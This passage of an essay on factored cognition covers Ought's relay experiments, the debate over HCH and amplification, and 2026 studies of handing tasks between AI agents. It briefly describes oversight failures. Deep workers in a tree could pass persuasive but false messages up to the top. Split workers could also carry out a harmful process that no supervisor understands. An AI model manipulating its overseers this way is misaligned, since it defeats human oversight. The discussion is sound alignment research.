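The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. They had not run a proper comparison, and players might have developed better methods with practice. The relay also differed from the tree the hypothesis describes, because people worked one after another and could read everything the earlier players had left. In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, in which each user saw a single question from a tree.

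One player later said that a turn was productive when the previous players had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The player could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other turns, the player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole time reading it.

Goldhaber came to think that when splitting a problem, people should first decide what each piece must return. A test for primes takes a number and returns yes or no, so one player can write it without knowing what it is for, and the next can use it without reading the code. Notes on everything tried so far have no defined input and output like this.

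### The comparison with companies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, that the relay's poor results were predictable. He mainly criticised HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which he called an infinite bureaucracy. HCH is an idealised tree in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult copies of their own, and so on without limit.

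Wentworth thinks companies divide work badly, even though they have strong financial reasons to do it well. One of his examples is a product designer who knows what the product should do but can't program, and works with an engineer who can. In his experience, a designer who also knows the code does far better than the pair. A business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together face the same difficulty. Most people in large organisations are trying to help, so he blames a shortage of coordination and good interfaces more than bad intentions.

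A participant had told him that players in the relay mostly repeated each other's work, until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand, and the published examples include relays in which players did build on earlier work.

Wentworth grants that some work splits well, such as work on production lines and in markets where many suppliers sell interchangeable products. He is also much more optimistic about splitting mathematics problems than about splitting anything that involves the real world. But aligning AI by this method would require splitting a very large number of subproblems, and a single one that people can't split could make the whole scheme fail.

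Others in the discussion objected that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth granted that a hundred people can get more done in a month than one person. But the hypothesis requires them to do it without any one of them doing a large share of the thinking, and few companies work like that.

He also described a failure that gets worse as the tree grows. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and instead return an urgent message for the person at the top, along with a persuasive argument. If the worker above is convinced, they pass it up another level. If one leaf in 10,000 does this, a tree with a million leaves produces 100 such messages. The most persuasive one is the most likely to reach the top, whether or not it is true, and nobody has to intend any harm. Short answers in a fixed form would leave less room for such messages, and Ought had named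 security as one advantage of keeping answers short.

### Shared values and nearly free labour

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, replied that HCH differs from a real organisation in two ways. First, real employees have different interests, even if most consciously try to help, while copies of one person would want the same things. Economists' explanations of why large firms exist and why monopolies are wasteful assume that people have different interests, and Dai argued that most of the inefficiency in these theories disappears without that assumption. Second, real employees are expensive. If a system could add coordinators at almost no cost, coordination might no longer be scarce.

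Wentworth answered that people with the same goal still need to find out how much each option would burden the others and whose contributions helped. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone competed for credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but they often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do. They negotiated much less after agreeing that anyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection.

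On cheap coordinators, Wentworth pointed out that if more coordination were so useful, organisations would already spend much of their budgets on it. Most don't, which suggests that each extra coordinator helps less than the last. He still gave Dai's point some weight, because good coordinators are very expensive and managers may avoid hiring potential rivals.

Dai agreed that learning about other people's costs takes work, but thought this might not matter much when labour is almost free. He felt Wentworth had not explained what would still go wrong with an unlimited supply of workers who shared the same values. Dai was still fairly sceptical of HCH overall.

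Wentworth agreed more readily with a point from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah argued that a company has to teach its way of working to every employee, so the effort grows with the number of people. A system made of copies of one model has to work out its method only once, so it can use a much more elaborate one. Wentworth replied that such methods should then be central to the proposals, and that testing them on people should be a high priority. The relay was not such a test, because its players were volunteers who had not agreed on a method in advance.

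Shah also noted that 100 rounds of iterated amplification, with two subquestions each, would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he saw no particular reason to expect this trend to reverse at very large sizes.

### Whether insight can be divided

Carrying out a plan may be easier to divide than thinking of one. A participant in the same discussion who had worked on hardware projects recalled that ten people designing a device had to explain things to each other constantly, until each understood much of the whole. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would not think of. The participant thought that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would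 have ruined the project.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an extreme case in MIRI's 2018 *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. A problem is split among workers who each start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop for good. Yudkowsky could not see how any number of such workers would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. They could follow written rules that amounted to running a more intelligent program, just as a clerk can carry out a calculation without understanding it. But none of them would know what the program was doing, so their good intentions would not affect the result, and the split would fail as oversight even though it produced an answer.

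Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful process in this way, and that amplification works only if it avoids this. He saw the rest as a disagreement about how far thinking can be decomposed. He wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks where the two of them expected different results and running the experiments.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises a similar doubt using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for sudden insights. In one puzzle he solved, the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and that house. Ramanujan said he knew as soon as he heard the puzzle that the answer was a continued fraction, a number written as fractions nested inside each other. His answer covered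 all streets with this property, whatever their length.

The work of checking the answer for this street is easy to split. There are 288 houses, and the answer is number 204. One worker can add the numbers from 1 to 203 while another adds those from 205 to 288, and both get 20,706. But neither sum would lead a worker to think of a continued fraction. According to the essay, explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results but probably couldn't reproduce the intuition that led him to them.

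A supervisor who receives a full proof only needs to verify it. The gap matters more when an AI recommends a research plan based on learned patterns it can't put into words, because there is no argument to split. One reply to the essay suggests that the supervisor could flag any computation the tree can't understand within a fixed budget as problematic. This rule is cautious, but the supervisor would have to give up some correct answers.

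Supporters of the hypothesis point out that the experiments with people have tested little of it. Ought talked early on about much larger trees, in which software reuses earlier answers and models learn to split tasks. Neither the relay nor Ought's film-review experiment included these. In iterated amplification the workers also improve, because each round trains them on answers from the previous one. Shah did not expect a small group of people, each with little time, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read, but he thinks amplification could work even if nobody ever demonstrates this.

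He may be right, but this makes the hypothesis hard to test. If failures in small groups don't count against it, small experiments can support it but not refute it.

### Passing on an unfinished discovery

Experiments with AI agents can be much larger. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes a relay in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It has to work out by trial and error that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and some mistakes end the attempt.

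A single agent made eight attempts at each world and kept the full record. In the relay, eight agents made one attempt each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. After eight attempts, the relay had got about as far as the single agent had after four. All six models did worse in the relay, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained with a full history.

The relay suffered more from how little each writer had seen than from the length of the notes. The designers had fitted the rules of each world into 300 characters, and a fairly weak model given their notes reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without them. But some rules become clear only after several attempts, and each writer had seen just one attempt and the previous note. Liu then let the writers read the records of all earlier attempts. On the worlds where the relay had lost most, notes of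 the same length now recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

These results partly support the objection about insight. Discovering a rule often required one reader to see all the evidence, but a short note was enough to use the rule afterwards. A split can therefore work if one subtask contains the whole discovery, though a supervisor then has to judge that subtask. With stronger models, the loss from splitting appeared in harder worlds instead.

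People may be better at this than models. The experiment was based on a 2021 study in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. The chains improved about as fast as individuals who could play as many lives as they liked. Both studies used chains, so neither shows how a tree of parallel workers would do.

In theory, an ideal single agent never needs to split a task. Anchan and Sen discuss proofs that an agent that uses its context perfectly does at least as well as any team with the same information, because a summary can lose information but can't add any. A team can do better only because real agents use long contexts imperfectly. According to *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), stronger models gain less from compressed handovers and are more sensitive to the information lost in them. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that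 delegation tends to help when the parts of a task have few links between them, while a single agent often does better on tightly connected work. Using more agents or more levels of recursion did not consistently improve results.

Better models therefore weaken one reason for splitting, getting a better answer, but they don't help a person who still can't read the whole record.

The largest successes of splitting are weak evidence that it works on problems that require insight. AI agents have divided up Lean proofs of millions of lines, but mathematicians had already proved those theorems. The model that made a million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle had received the strategy in advance.

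### Letting ordinary code do the pieces

Splitting a task sometimes reveals subtasks that don't need a person or a model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested nine models on editing 3D scenes from written requests. They ranged from one with 494 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, to some of Anthropic's strongest. To follow a request like "make the roof red", a system has to find the right object, choose an operation and fill in the values.

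At first each model did the whole job. The smallest found the right objects in 5% of the test cases for that step, and the best in 68%. Gowda then had ordinary code find the objects and choose the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and left the rest to the models. Eight of the nine models now scored 91% on finding objects, and all nine scored 86% on choosing operations.

The models scored alike because code did these steps for them, so the design guaranteed the result, as Gowda acknowledges. All nine models improved overall, but six did worse at choosing the right operation because they had already chosen it at least 95% of the time without the code. The smallest model improved most, from 27% to 85%, while the best rose only from 89% to 90%.

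The models alone handled one task, naming an unlabelled object from a description of it. Scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the two strongest, a difference of only three answers out of nine. Gowda considers this task impossible to split, but reports no attempt to divide it into smaller questions, such as what shape the object is and what it is attached to. The study shows that code can take over the parts of a task that have a known method, but it doesn't test whether people or models can split the rest.

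The steps now done by code also depend on the step that still needs a person, because the code can find the roof only after a person has labelled it.
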